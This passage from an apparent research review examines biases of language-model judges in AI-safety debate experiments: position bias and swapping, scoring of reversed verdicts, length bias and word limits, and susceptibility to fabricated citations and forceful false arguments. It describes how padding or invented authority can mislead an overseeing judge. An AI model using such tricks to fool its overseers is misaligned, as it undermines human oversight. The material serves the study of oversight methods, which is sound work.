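The same bias lowers accuracy less when the evidence is strong. With $d = 3$, an unbiased judge scores 95.3% and a judge with $b = 1$ averages 93.1%, a loss of 2 points. Even after swapping, the bias also makes differences between protocols look too small. If the judge has evidence of strength 1 with debate and 0.5 without it, an unbiased judge gains about 11 points from debate, but a judge with $b = 2$ gains about 6 after swapping.

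If the judge gives a probability for each answer, experimenters may recover some of the loss by averaging the log-odds from the two readings before choosing an answer. In the model, $d+b$ and $d-b$ average to $d$, so the bias cancels.

Averaging the two readings removes the bias only if it shifts the judge by the same amount in both, and with real judges the shift can differ. When GPT-4-Turbo reversed its decision after the sides were swapped, with more than 98% confidence each time, its log-odds went from at least 3.9 in one direction to at least 3.9 in the other. Averaging two such readings leaves a small difference between two large numbers, both from an overconfident judge.

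Asking the judge several times in the same order and taking the majority verdict reduces random error, but it is no substitute for swapping because every vote has the same position bias. Khan and colleagues found that majority voting with GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy in debate by 4 points, and that three votes were enough for stable results.

The swap also does not correct any bias that stays with the argument. An argument is the same length in either position, and a text from the judge's own model family keeps its style. In the model, these biases act like extra evidence. In both readings, they add to $d$ when they favour the truth and subtract from it when they favour the wrong answer. A swapped result can therefore be free of position bias and still be wrong about which side had the better case.

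### How to count a reversed verdict

After a swap, each debate falls into one of three groups: the judge was right both times, wrong both times, or reversed its verdict. Suppose that 100 debates split into 60, 15 and 25, respectively. The judge's accuracy is 60% if reversals count as wrong, 72.5% if each counts as half right, and 80% if they are excluded.

The choice can also change which protocol does better. In the table, the second protocol has more consistent verdicts. The judge is right both times in 68 debates, wrong both times in 27, and reverses its verdict in 5.

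| Treatment of reversed verdicts | First protocol (60, 15, 25) | Second protocol (68, 27, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two verdicts | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Drop the debate | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| Count the debate as an error | 60.0% | 68.0% |

The first protocol wins under two of the rules and loses by 8 points under the other. A reader who sees only one percentage for each protocol cannot know this.

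Averaging the scores from both orders gives half a point to each debate whose verdict changes when the order is swapped, since exactly one of the two verdicts is right. It keeps every question in the sample, and a judge that guesses at random still scores 50%. Khan and colleagues in effect did this by keeping a balanced set of original and swapped transcripts. Counting a changed verdict as a tie worth half a point produces the same score.

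Dropping reversed debates measures how accurate the judge is when it is consistent. The remaining debates are probably easier than the full set, so the score will usually be higher than the judge would achieve on all of them. The result can still be useful if the paper states how many debates are left. Khan and colleagues similarly filtered their human judges' verdicts, but by confidence instead of consistency. When they discarded static-debate judgements with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy was 94%. A score of 80% on three-quarters of the debates would be informative in the same way, but it should not appear beside another protocol's score on the full set.

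Counting reversals as errors measures how often the judge finds the truth in both orders. This rule lowers the baseline to 25% for a judge that guesses independently each time, and to zero for one that always picks A. A score of 45% would therefore be well above guessing under this rule but below it under the others. Papers could avoid most of these problems by publishing the three counts, so that readers can apply the rule they need.

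### Why swapping lowered scores on adversarial pairs

In April 2026, Soumik reported that swapping made judges less accurate on difficult comparisons. He used about 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Each judge first compared the pairs in one order with a simple prompt, and then in both orders.

| Judge | One order | Both orders | Change in points |
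|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | −11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | −6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | −1.5 |

The first three drops remained statistically significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. In the text, Soumik describes the losses as 3 to 13 points, which does not match these figures.

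The rule for combining verdicts can explain the drops. As with the chatbot answers, Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. He counted a tie as an error whenever the benchmark named a better answer, which LLMBar does for its pairs. A judge that was right in the first order but wrong in the second therefore got no credit.

Under this rule, a judge's score is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders. That share cannot be higher than its score in the first order alone, apart from small random differences between runs. A fall in the score was therefore close to inevitable and is weak evidence that the judges became less accurate.

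GPT-4o's result shows how much the score could depend on the rule. Its score fell by 11.1 points, roughly the share of pairs it judged correctly in the first order and incorrectly in the second. If it switched from incorrect to correct equally often, its average accuracy over the two orders would still be 73.4%. Soumik did not report accuracy in the second order, but he released the individual verdicts, so other researchers can calculate it.

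He gives a similar explanation, that recording ties discards correct verdicts on clear-cut pairs, but he also advises against swapping for adversarial or high-stakes evaluation. The results support a narrower recommendation against recording a tie when a tie can never be correct.

The same rule did no harm on MT-Bench, the set of ordinary chatbot answers. Human raters called 97 of its 400 comparisons ties, so counting a reversal as a tie could produce a correct verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties when it read the answers in one order and 51 when it read them in both orders, and its agreement with the raters rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges improved by between 0.7 and 3 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant. Debate experiments with an answer key resemble LLMBar more than MT-Bench, because one of the two answers is always correct.

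Soumik also tested whether judges would be more consistent with a more demanding prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Under this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's ties with the swap fell from 33% to 12%, and he concludes that the prompt reduced disagreement between the two orders.

His own counts suggest another explanation: reasoning first may have made Claude more willing to choose a winner without making it less sensitive to order. In a single order, Claude called a tie in 24% of comparisons with the simple prompt and in 4% when he asked it to reason first. Swapping the order raised the tie rate by 8 or 9 percentage points in either case. With the demanding prompt, GPT-4o had as many ties after swapping as before, and the other three judges had slightly more. Debate judges usually reason before giving a verdict, but on this evidence experimenters should still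 expect swapping the order to reverse some verdicts.

### Using one order for each question

Sometimes an experimenter cannot have the same judge read both versions of a debate. A person will remember the first version, so Khan and colleagues randomised the position of the answers for their human judges. Experimenters can also put the true side first on half the questions and second on the rest. With hundreds of questions, either method should give a reasonably fair estimate of overall accuracy. With only a few questions, differences between them can look like an effect of speaking order.

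Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read one AI debate each and decide which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. Their main experiment tested persuasive wording, but they also compared speaking orders. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who read debates without altered wording, the figures were 75% and 32%.

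The paper treats this as a substantial order effect, with a p-value below 0.001. But the debates covered only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The table shows accuracy by story for the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, along with the verdicts of six model judges on the unaltered debates.

| Story | True side spoke | People correct | Model judges correct |
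|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

People's accuracy differed by 22 points between the last two stories, even though both had the same speaking order. That gap is as large as the difference the paper attributes to order, so the first two stories may just have been easier. If order had no effect, there would still be a one in six chance that the two easiest of the four stories were the two in which the true side spoke first. The p-value is much smaller than that because the calculation treats each of the 369 people as separate evidence, although the order varied only between stories.

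People's explanations suggest one way the stories differed. In *The Diamond Necklace*, heel marks in the carpet point to the culprit. People who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. In the two stories where the true side spoke second, hardly anyone based a decision on physical evidence. Those stories may have offered fewer useful clues, whichever side spoke first.

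The appendix reports no adjustment for story in the analysis of speaking order, although the researchers do consider story difficulty elsewhere in the appendix when they interpret people's explanations. It says the balanced design allowed them to estimate the effect of order without confounding. The design does prevent confounding with the persuasive wording, which they gave to each side in every story, but not with the stories themselves, because each story has only one speaking order. Adding story to the statistical model would not solve the problem, because the two orders cannot be compared within any story.

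A second result in the paper has the same weakness. People chose the side with persuasive wording 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. They again favored the first speaker, but in each story the first speaker always accused the same suspect, and people may have found that suspect more plausible.

The model judges leaned the other way on the unaltered debates, where they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. This is slight evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the human result, since the models should also have done better on the first two stories if those were easier for every kind of reader. But each set of 12 verdicts comes from just two debates, and the models may have noticed different clues. Before collecting the data, Liu and colleagues planned to compare people with models, but they left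 that comparison out of the analysis.

Showing each story in both orders to different people would have separated the two explanations. This might not have required new debates. The judge reads the speeches one after another, but the prompts told each model to reply to a fixed summary of the opponent's claim and ignore the opponent's actual wording. The researchers could therefore probably have swapped the two speeches within each stage, much as Khan and colleagues did within each round, and then compared people who read the same story in different orders.

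## Judges that favour longer arguments

Swapping the order of the arguments does not remove a judge's preference for longer ones. This preference is also harder to interpret than a preference for position, because a longer argument may deserve to win. A debater can use 50 more words to quote another line of the story or answer another objection. Preferring the longer argument is a fault only if the extra words add nothing, for example because they repeat the debater's first point.

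*Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines length bias as a preference for longer responses over shorter ones of similar quality. To measure it, an experimenter has to change a text's length without changing its content, usually by padding it with words that add no information. A judge that evaluates content should call a tie or prefer the shorter version, while a judge with length bias will prefer the padded one. The experimenter can also cut informative sentences from a text, but both kinds of judge should then prefer the longer version, so this test shows only whether the judge detects missing content.

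The same method would work on a finished debate. The experimenter would pad the correct side's arguments in one copy and the wrong side's in another, then check whether the judge tends to favour the padded side. The opponent's replies would still make sense, because the padding adds no new points to answer. In a third copy, the experimenter could add a relevant quotation of the same length as the padding, to see how much more the judge values evidence than extra length.

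Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates about a hidden story in which the debaters used only quotations, only prose, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations only, less accurate with both, and least accurate with prose only. Prose lowered accuracy because it made lying easier for the debater defending the wrong answer.

### The word-limit tournament

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of argument length in a tournament on 291 questions. The six debaters were three copies of Claude 2.1 and three of GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters' Elo ratings rose notably with the word limit, and the researchers concluded that the judge preferred long arguments to "shorter, more truthful responses".

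Longer arguments won more often in the tournament, but this doesn't show that they were less truthful, because an Elo rating counts wins with the wrong answer as well as the right one. The debaters also wrote the longer arguments from scratch and could use the extra space for more quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this bias is difficult to separate from the quality of an argument.

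Some of the rise in Elo was probably deserved. In the padding test by Zheng and colleagues, an earlier version of GPT-4 rarely preferred the padded list, so GPT-4 judges could at least recognise crude repetition. But debaters may pad more subtly, and the tournament had no condition that added words without adding evidence.

The effect of length on ratings made other improvements hard to measure. In critique-and-refinement, for example, a critic with access to the story suggests changes to an argument and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often than the originals, but they were also much longer. Since a debater could raise its rating just by writing more, the researchers could not tell whether the critic had improved the arguments.

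After the researchers limited argument length, the benefit of refining arguments with critiques mostly disappeared for GPT-4-Turbo as a debater. The version that used the most helpful of 16 critiques beat the plain version in 50.4% of debates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 50.6% with Claude 2.1. With 582 debates per match, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so neither result differs reliably from 50%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the refined version won 54.1%. For Claude 2.1 as a debater, using the better of two critiques gave win rates between 54.4% and 56.4%, depending on the judge. Length may therefore explain much of GPT-4-Turbo's earlier gain, although the researchers also revised their prompts during the project.

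### Limiting the length of arguments

The debaters often missed the word count they were asked for, and Claude sometimes exceeded it by 70 words. Khan and colleagues therefore used a four-step procedure that combined the request with rejection sampling, which means generating more arguments than needed and discarding those that break a rule.

1. The prompt asks for about 100 words and repeats the limit just before the debater writes.
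2. The program generates three candidates for every argument it needs.
3. It rejects candidates with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words.
4. If too few candidates remain, it makes up the number from the rejected ones. It cuts those that are too long and adds a visible mark to show that the text is truncated. If the cut falls inside a quotation, the program closes the quotation so that it can still check the wording against the story.

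When a critic could make five points, debaters tried to include all of them and ignored the word limit, so the researchers also limited critics to two points and 150 words.

A consultant has no opponent, so with the same word limit it would give the judge half as many words as a debate. Debate might then do better just because the judge reads more about the story. To prevent this, the researchers doubled the consultant's word target and both of its limits, which gives the two protocols the same maximum of 900 words. They first tried this with human judges on 16 questions. Accuracy was still higher with debate than with consultancy, so the advantage of debate in that experiment did not come from longer transcripts.

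### Problems that remain with word limits

An argument of 150 words is still more than twice as long as one of 70. GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to 100 words, while the other models varied more, and refined arguments tended to be longer than unrefined ones. When two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate each other without critics, their arguments are therefore likely to be similar in length. Length could have a larger effect on Elo ratings, which come from matches between different debaters.

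Truncation is more of a problem for debaters that often miss the range. Suppose that, for a debater without best-of-N, each candidate has an independent 80% chance of falling within the range. All three candidates will miss it for one argument in 125. If the chance is only 50%, all three will miss it for one argument in eight, and the judge may see a text that ends abruptly, with a mark showing that it was cut. The cut can also remove the conclusion or the best quotation.

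A debater using best-of-16 is much less likely to need this fallback. It starts with 48 candidates, so even if each has a 50% chance of falling outside the range, the chance of having fewer than 16 valid ones is less than 1%. The scoring model can then choose a complete argument over any truncated ones. Avoiding truncation could therefore account for some of best-of-N's measured advantage over a single sample, especially for models that follow word limits poorly. Publishing the number of truncated arguments for each debater would show whether this matters.

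Two arguments of equal length can also differ in how much evidence they contain. Refuting a one-sentence false claim may take several quotations and an explanation of when each event happened. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, the judge would have had to make a large inference or a guess beyond the text. A strict length limit may prevent the truthful debater from making its case on such questions, and lower accuracy even if the judge has no length bias.

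Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after two rounds. In consultancy, accuracy increased with the number of rounds, perhaps because the judge's questions made it less willing to agree with the consultant. The accuracy gap between debate and consultancy therefore depends on transcript length, even when both have the same word limit.

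In a separate experiment with human judges, the researchers compared debates with arguments of 80–110 words to debates with arguments of 300–350 words. Across all their human experiments with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, despite differences in word limits, models and prompts. This suggests that people can judge debates well at a range of lengths. The results do not show whether people prefer the longer of two arguments, because both debaters had the same word limit.

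### Adjusting for length after judging

Researchers can also estimate, without changing the texts, what the judge would have chosen if the texts had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark with 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average probability is the model's win rate.

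They fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference for model $m$ over baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = s\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{\sigma}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $s$ is the logistic function. The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, represents the overall difference in quality between the models. In the second term, $L_m-L_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 extra words to 600 matters less than going from none to 100. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers get the adjusted win rate by removing the length term and averaging the predictions over all the instructions.

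"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its regression-based adjustment for length by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. The adjustment changed these rates to 41.9% and 51.6%, which reduced the gap from 41.4 to 9.7 percentage points. The remaining gap could be bias that the regression missed, or a real loss of quality in the concise answers.

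The adjusted ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). This is encouraging, but users may like long answers too, so the adjusted ranking could match their votes and still be partly affected by length.

Khan and colleagues controlled length with word limits rather than a regression, but a similar adjustment would be possible for debates. With an answer key, a simple version predicts whether the judge picks the correct answer:

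$$P(\text{correct}) = s\left(d+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{L_{\text{true}}-L_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

The strength of the evidence is $d$, and $L_{\text{true}}$ and $L_{\text{false}}$ are the numbers of words that the truthful side and its opponent wrote. If $d=0.5$, $\phi=1$, and the truthful side writes one standard deviation more than its opponent, the judge will be right 78% of the time, compared with 62% if the arguments were equally long.

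The regression can detect length bias only if the difference in length varies between debates. If the truthful side always wrote more by the same amount, a judge with stronger evidence ($d=1.26$) and no length bias would also score 78%, and the data could not distinguish the two explanations. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection to AlpacaEval, which does not check whether each model has produced both long and short answers. The paper suggests prompting models for answers of different lengths where necessary. A word-limit tournament would provide that variation for debaters, but the estimate of length bias would be imprecise if the range of permitted lengths were narrow.

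In debate, it is also less clear that researchers should adjust for length. If the truthful debater writes more because the story contains more evidence for its answer, its longer arguments may deserve to win. Adjusting for length would then remove part of the benefit of debate along with the bias. Including the number of relevant quotations in the regression might help, but someone would have to decide which quotations are relevant.

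Concessions could also distort the regression. A debater that gives up on defending the wrong answer may write only a short concession, and the regression could attribute its loss to length. Dubois and colleagues anticipated a similar problem, in which a developer deliberately truncates answers that a model does badly on. They slightly penalise large values of $\phi_m$ so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. Debate researchers could also remove concessions before fitting the regression and report how many they removed.

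### Differences between judge models

The five judges that Soumik tested in 2025 responded differently to length. He tested the effect of padding with 50 pairs of answers, in which the base version averaged 64 words and the expanded version 178. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which were supposed to add detail but no new facts. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one, so 0 means no overall preference.

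Another 25 pairs each contained a good answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, stopping at the end of a sentence. The table shows each judge's padding score under three prompts and how often each judge preferred the complete answer.

| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, reasoning first | Padding score, reasoning and criteria in both orders | Preferred the complete answer, simple prompt |
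|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and both Gemini models preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. One passage in the paper still describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, which these corrected figures contradict.

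The evidence of a length preference is stronger for Llama than for Claude. If Llama never called a tie, its score of +0.44 means that it chose the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times, which would rarely happen by chance. Claude's score of −0.12, also without ties, would mean that it chose the longer answer 22 times and the shorter one 28 times, which could easily happen by chance. Claude may have called many ties, which would make its score stronger evidence, but it is too early to say that Claude prefers shorter arguments.

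In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the rewrite meant to expand the original answer came out shorter. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so choosing the longer answer sometimes meant choosing the original over a shortened rewrite. Those choices may reflect content missing from the rewrite rather than a preference for padding. Analysing the other 34 pairs separately would give a cleaner measure.

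Soumik argues that because every judge could recognise a complete answer, the padding results cannot be due to length alone. This does not follow for Llama and Gemini, because a judge that simply chose the longer text would also prefer both the padded and the complete answers, as he says himself when explaining the test. The test with cut answers is more informative about Claude, which preferred the complete version every time. Its slight preference for shorter answers in the padding test was therefore not a general dislike of length.

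When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. He suggests that the more elaborate prompts may have made the longer answers seem more thorough. These scores support Wei and colleagues' practice of treating each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. Debate judges usually reason before choosing, so the scores with reasoning are probably more relevant, and none of them shows a preference for shorter answers.

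### Debate results with a single judge

The size of these differences matters when a debate experiment uses only one judge. The next table estimates how three of the judges would perform if they all weighed the arguments equally well and were 73% accurate when neither side is longer. It converts each judge's score with reasoning into log-odds, counting ties as half a win for each side, and adds the result to the strength of the evidence or subtracts it.

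| Judge | Accuracy if the truthful side is longer | Accuracy if the wrong side is longer | Elo advantage from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 88% | 50% | 173 |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 71% | 21 |

If the truthful side always wrote more, Llama's measured accuracy would be 13 points higher than Claude's, even though both judges had read the same arguments and weighed the evidence equally well. If the wrong side always wrote more, Llama would do no better than guessing. The last column shows the rating difference between two equally good debaters when one writes longer arguments. With Llama as judge, this difference is larger than the 141-point lead that GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had over plain Claude 2.1 across the model judges used by Khan and colleagues.

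These figures are only illustrative, and the effect of length is likely to be smaller in a controlled debate. The expanded answers were on average 2.8 times as long as the base versions, whereas word limits usually keep debaters' arguments much closer in length. An opponent in a debate can also point out repetition, which nobody does when a judge compares chatbot answers.

A second judge is a useful check if it responds differently to length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama come from different companies but had similar padding scores, so their agreement would not rule out a shared preference for longer arguments. Experimenters could also split their existing debates by whether the truthful side or the wrong side wrote more, then report accuracy for each group. A large difference would suggest length bias, though the questions may also be harder in debates where the wrong side wrote more.

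Khan and colleagues used several judges for their tournament of 20 debaters, and refined arguments ranked differently depending on the judge. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and eight critiques came eighth when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, fifth with Claude 2.1 and fourth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Since refined arguments tended to be longer, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo may have given more weight to length. But GPT-4-Turbo also scored the candidates for best-of-N, so debaters that relied on best-of-N alone may have done better with it as judge because it had already selected the arguments it scored highest.

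## Judges that favour confident, technical or authoritative wording

Two arguments of the same length can differ in how confident they sound. One debater may write that a character certainly never left the house, while the other writes that she probably stayed home. A judge that cannot read the story may take the first debater's certainty as a sign of better evidence.

Outside a debate, this can be a reasonable inference. If people sound certain about 60% of the true things they write and 30% of the false ones, a certain tone doubles the odds that a claim is true. In general, a tone $T$ should change the log-odds of a claim by

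$$\log\frac{P(T\mid\text{true})}{P(T\mid\text{false})}$$

In a debate, the experimenters assign the answers and tell both debaters to win. If a debater would sound equally sure of either answer, its tone is not evidence of which answer is correct, and the judge should ignore it. A model judge that learned from ordinary writing may still treat tone as evidence. Tone carries some information if debaters sound less sure when they defend a wrong answer, as models trained to be honest may do, but selecting debaters for persuasiveness will tend to remove that difference.

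Citations, jargon and tidy formatting can also sway model judges. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, defines authority bias as a judge's tendency to give weight to references to books, websites or famous people. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), another survey, lists preferences for authoritative-looking and well-formatted answers among the biases that all model judges share. Asking the judge for its reasons may not expose this bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and Aji that model judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers, then justified the choice by praising the style.

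A debater's confident wording is different from a judge's confidence in its own verdict. A judge can side with the more assertive debater and still give its answer only a 55% chance of being right. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge under every protocol, whereas people judging debates were underconfident. In consultancy, even GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts were not highly accurate.

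### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether a judge would choose a forcefully argued false answer over a plainly stated true one. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One debater explained the correct answer neutrally and concisely, while the other argued emotionally for a wrong answer and was told to show no doubt. Each wrote a single text, so neither could reply to the other, and the judge read them in random order.

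The researchers ran this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the same model family for the debaters and the judge. They set word limits from 30 to 300 in steps of 30. The judge rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided this rating by 5 and multiplied the result by the probability the model gave to its preferred answer. In their example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a combined confidence of 0.736.

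They then weighted the judge's errors by this confidence, $c_i$:

$$\text{weighted override rate} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{errors}} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

The confidence-weighted error rate depends on both how often a judge is wrong and how confident it is in its right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30 of 100 questions. If its confidence is 0.8 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, the weighted rate is 21%. If its confidence is 0.5 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, the rate is 41%, even though the number of errors is the same.

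Most models had their lowest weighted rates at limits of 90 to 120 words. With longer texts, Mistral 7B's rate rose again, while Phi-4 14B's stayed low and fairly steady, although Phi-4 often remained confident when it was wrong. The lower rates at medium lengths could come from fewer errors or from less confident ones. The paper shows the rates only in charts, without exact values.

The design also cannot show that tone caused the errors, because the forceful debater always had the wrong answer. One question was which Spanish club with "Real" in its name helped found La Liga and played in white and black. The correct answer is Real Unión, but a small model might choose Real Madrid whatever tone the debater used. The forceful side may also have written more, since only the other side had to be concise. Running the same questions with both sides neutral, and again with the forceful tone on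 the correct side, would separate these explanations.

### Fabricated citations, assertive phrasing and formatting

More recent judges also fail when a wrong answer comes with false credentials. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests of 500 answer pairs each. In every pair, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the wrong answer to look better and the correct one to look plain or worse.

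The authority test added invented studies, institutions and scholarly terms to wrong answers from TruthfulQA. The confidence test also used TruthfulQA answers; a wrong one might begin "It is definitively established that" and the correct one "It is possible that". The formatting test used school mathematics problems and presented wrong solutions with equations, labels and step headings, and correct ones as plain text. The researchers randomised the order of the answers and checked 50 examples per test to make sure the rewriting had not changed the facts.

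They then tried three remedies. In the first, they warned the judge about the bias by name in the prompt before it decided. In the second, an outside critic, which another team had trained to detect bias, reviewed the judge's first verdict and prompted it to reconsider. In the third, self-critique, the judge reviewed its own first verdict. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

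| Test | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Outside critic | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
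| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 95.6% |

Fabricated authority caused far more errors than assertive phrasing. Gemma did no better than guessing on the authority test but was right 92.8% of the time on the confidence test. Both tests took their questions from the same benchmark, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain most of its errors on the authority test. Tone is not the only cause either, because a real study with the same finding would be evidence, and the judge has no means of checking whether the study exists.

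The high scores for confidence and formatting are reassuring, but these judges could often work out the answer themselves. A judge that can solve a school mathematics problem can ignore the headings. Tone might matter more in debates about a story hidden from the judge, because the judge can't work out the answer alone.

Yin and colleagues also did not report how well the judges did on the original answers, so readers cannot tell from the table which errors came from bias and which were ordinary mistakes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, designed a test with such a baseline. A judge compares a better answer with a worse one, then compares them again after the researchers add a fake book reference to the worse answer. The judge also repeats the original comparison unchanged. If 95% of verdicts stay the same on repetition but only 85% do after the fake reference is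 added, the reference accounts for about 10 percentage points of the change.

### What warnings and critics recover

On the authority test, warnings removed 40% to 56% of errors, depending on the judge, while self-critique removed 26% to 39% and the outside critic 11% to 22%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 pairs wrong with the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of these and self-critique fixed 28. Often, when self-critique failed, the model had identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still classed its verdict as unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

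Self-critique helped more widely, improving 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias across these three tests and four others. Warnings lowered all three formatting scores, but by no more than 4 verdicts in 500. The outside critic lowered five of the nine scores in the table. Yin and colleagues suggest that its training on other biases did not transfer to these. But its training also covered position bias, and it still made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

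Experimenters may not know which bias to name in a self-critique prompt. Claude's authority score rose from 78.8% to 80.8% when the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", compared with 84.4% when it named the bias. The score was also 84.4% when the prompt defined all seven biases without saying which applied.

All these gains come from tests in which the wrong answer always had the misleading feature. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the authority test, so the results cannot show whether a warning makes the judge fairer or just more likely to reject answers with citations.

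Suppose Claude would score 85% on the authority questions if neither answer had a citation. Its 78.8% with a citation on the wrong answer would then reflect a bias of 0.42 in log-odds towards the cited answer, and its 90.6% after the warning a bias of 0.53 against it. With the same biases, if the correct answer had the citation instead, the warning would lower Claude's accuracy from about 90% to 77%. Averaged over both placements, accuracy would be 84% with or without the warning. The 85% is only an assumption, but experimenters could check whether the warning reverses the bias by also putting citations on the correct answers.

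That check is especially important in debate experiments, because the truthful debater often has genuine quotations and wins by using them. A warning that made the judge discount cited evidence in general could remove the advantage debate is supposed to give the truthful debater.

### Persuasive techniques on either side of a debate

In their detective-story study, Liu and colleagues at Brown University used each technique for the true side in some debates and the false side in others. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had suspected. Both models had the whole story, while participants read only the debate.

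Each side presented its facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. To make the altered debates, the researchers regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal and left everything else unchanged. Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones (two versions for each combination of four techniques and two sides), for a total of 68 debates.

The researchers excluded 31 of the 400 people who completed the study, 29 for reading too fast and two for failing a simple question about the story. The remaining 369 earned a small bonus if their verdict was correct. The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002). The table gives the estimates for each technique.

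| Technique | Change to one side's argument and rebuttal | Shift in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Returns to one early point and weighs later evidence against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacy | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
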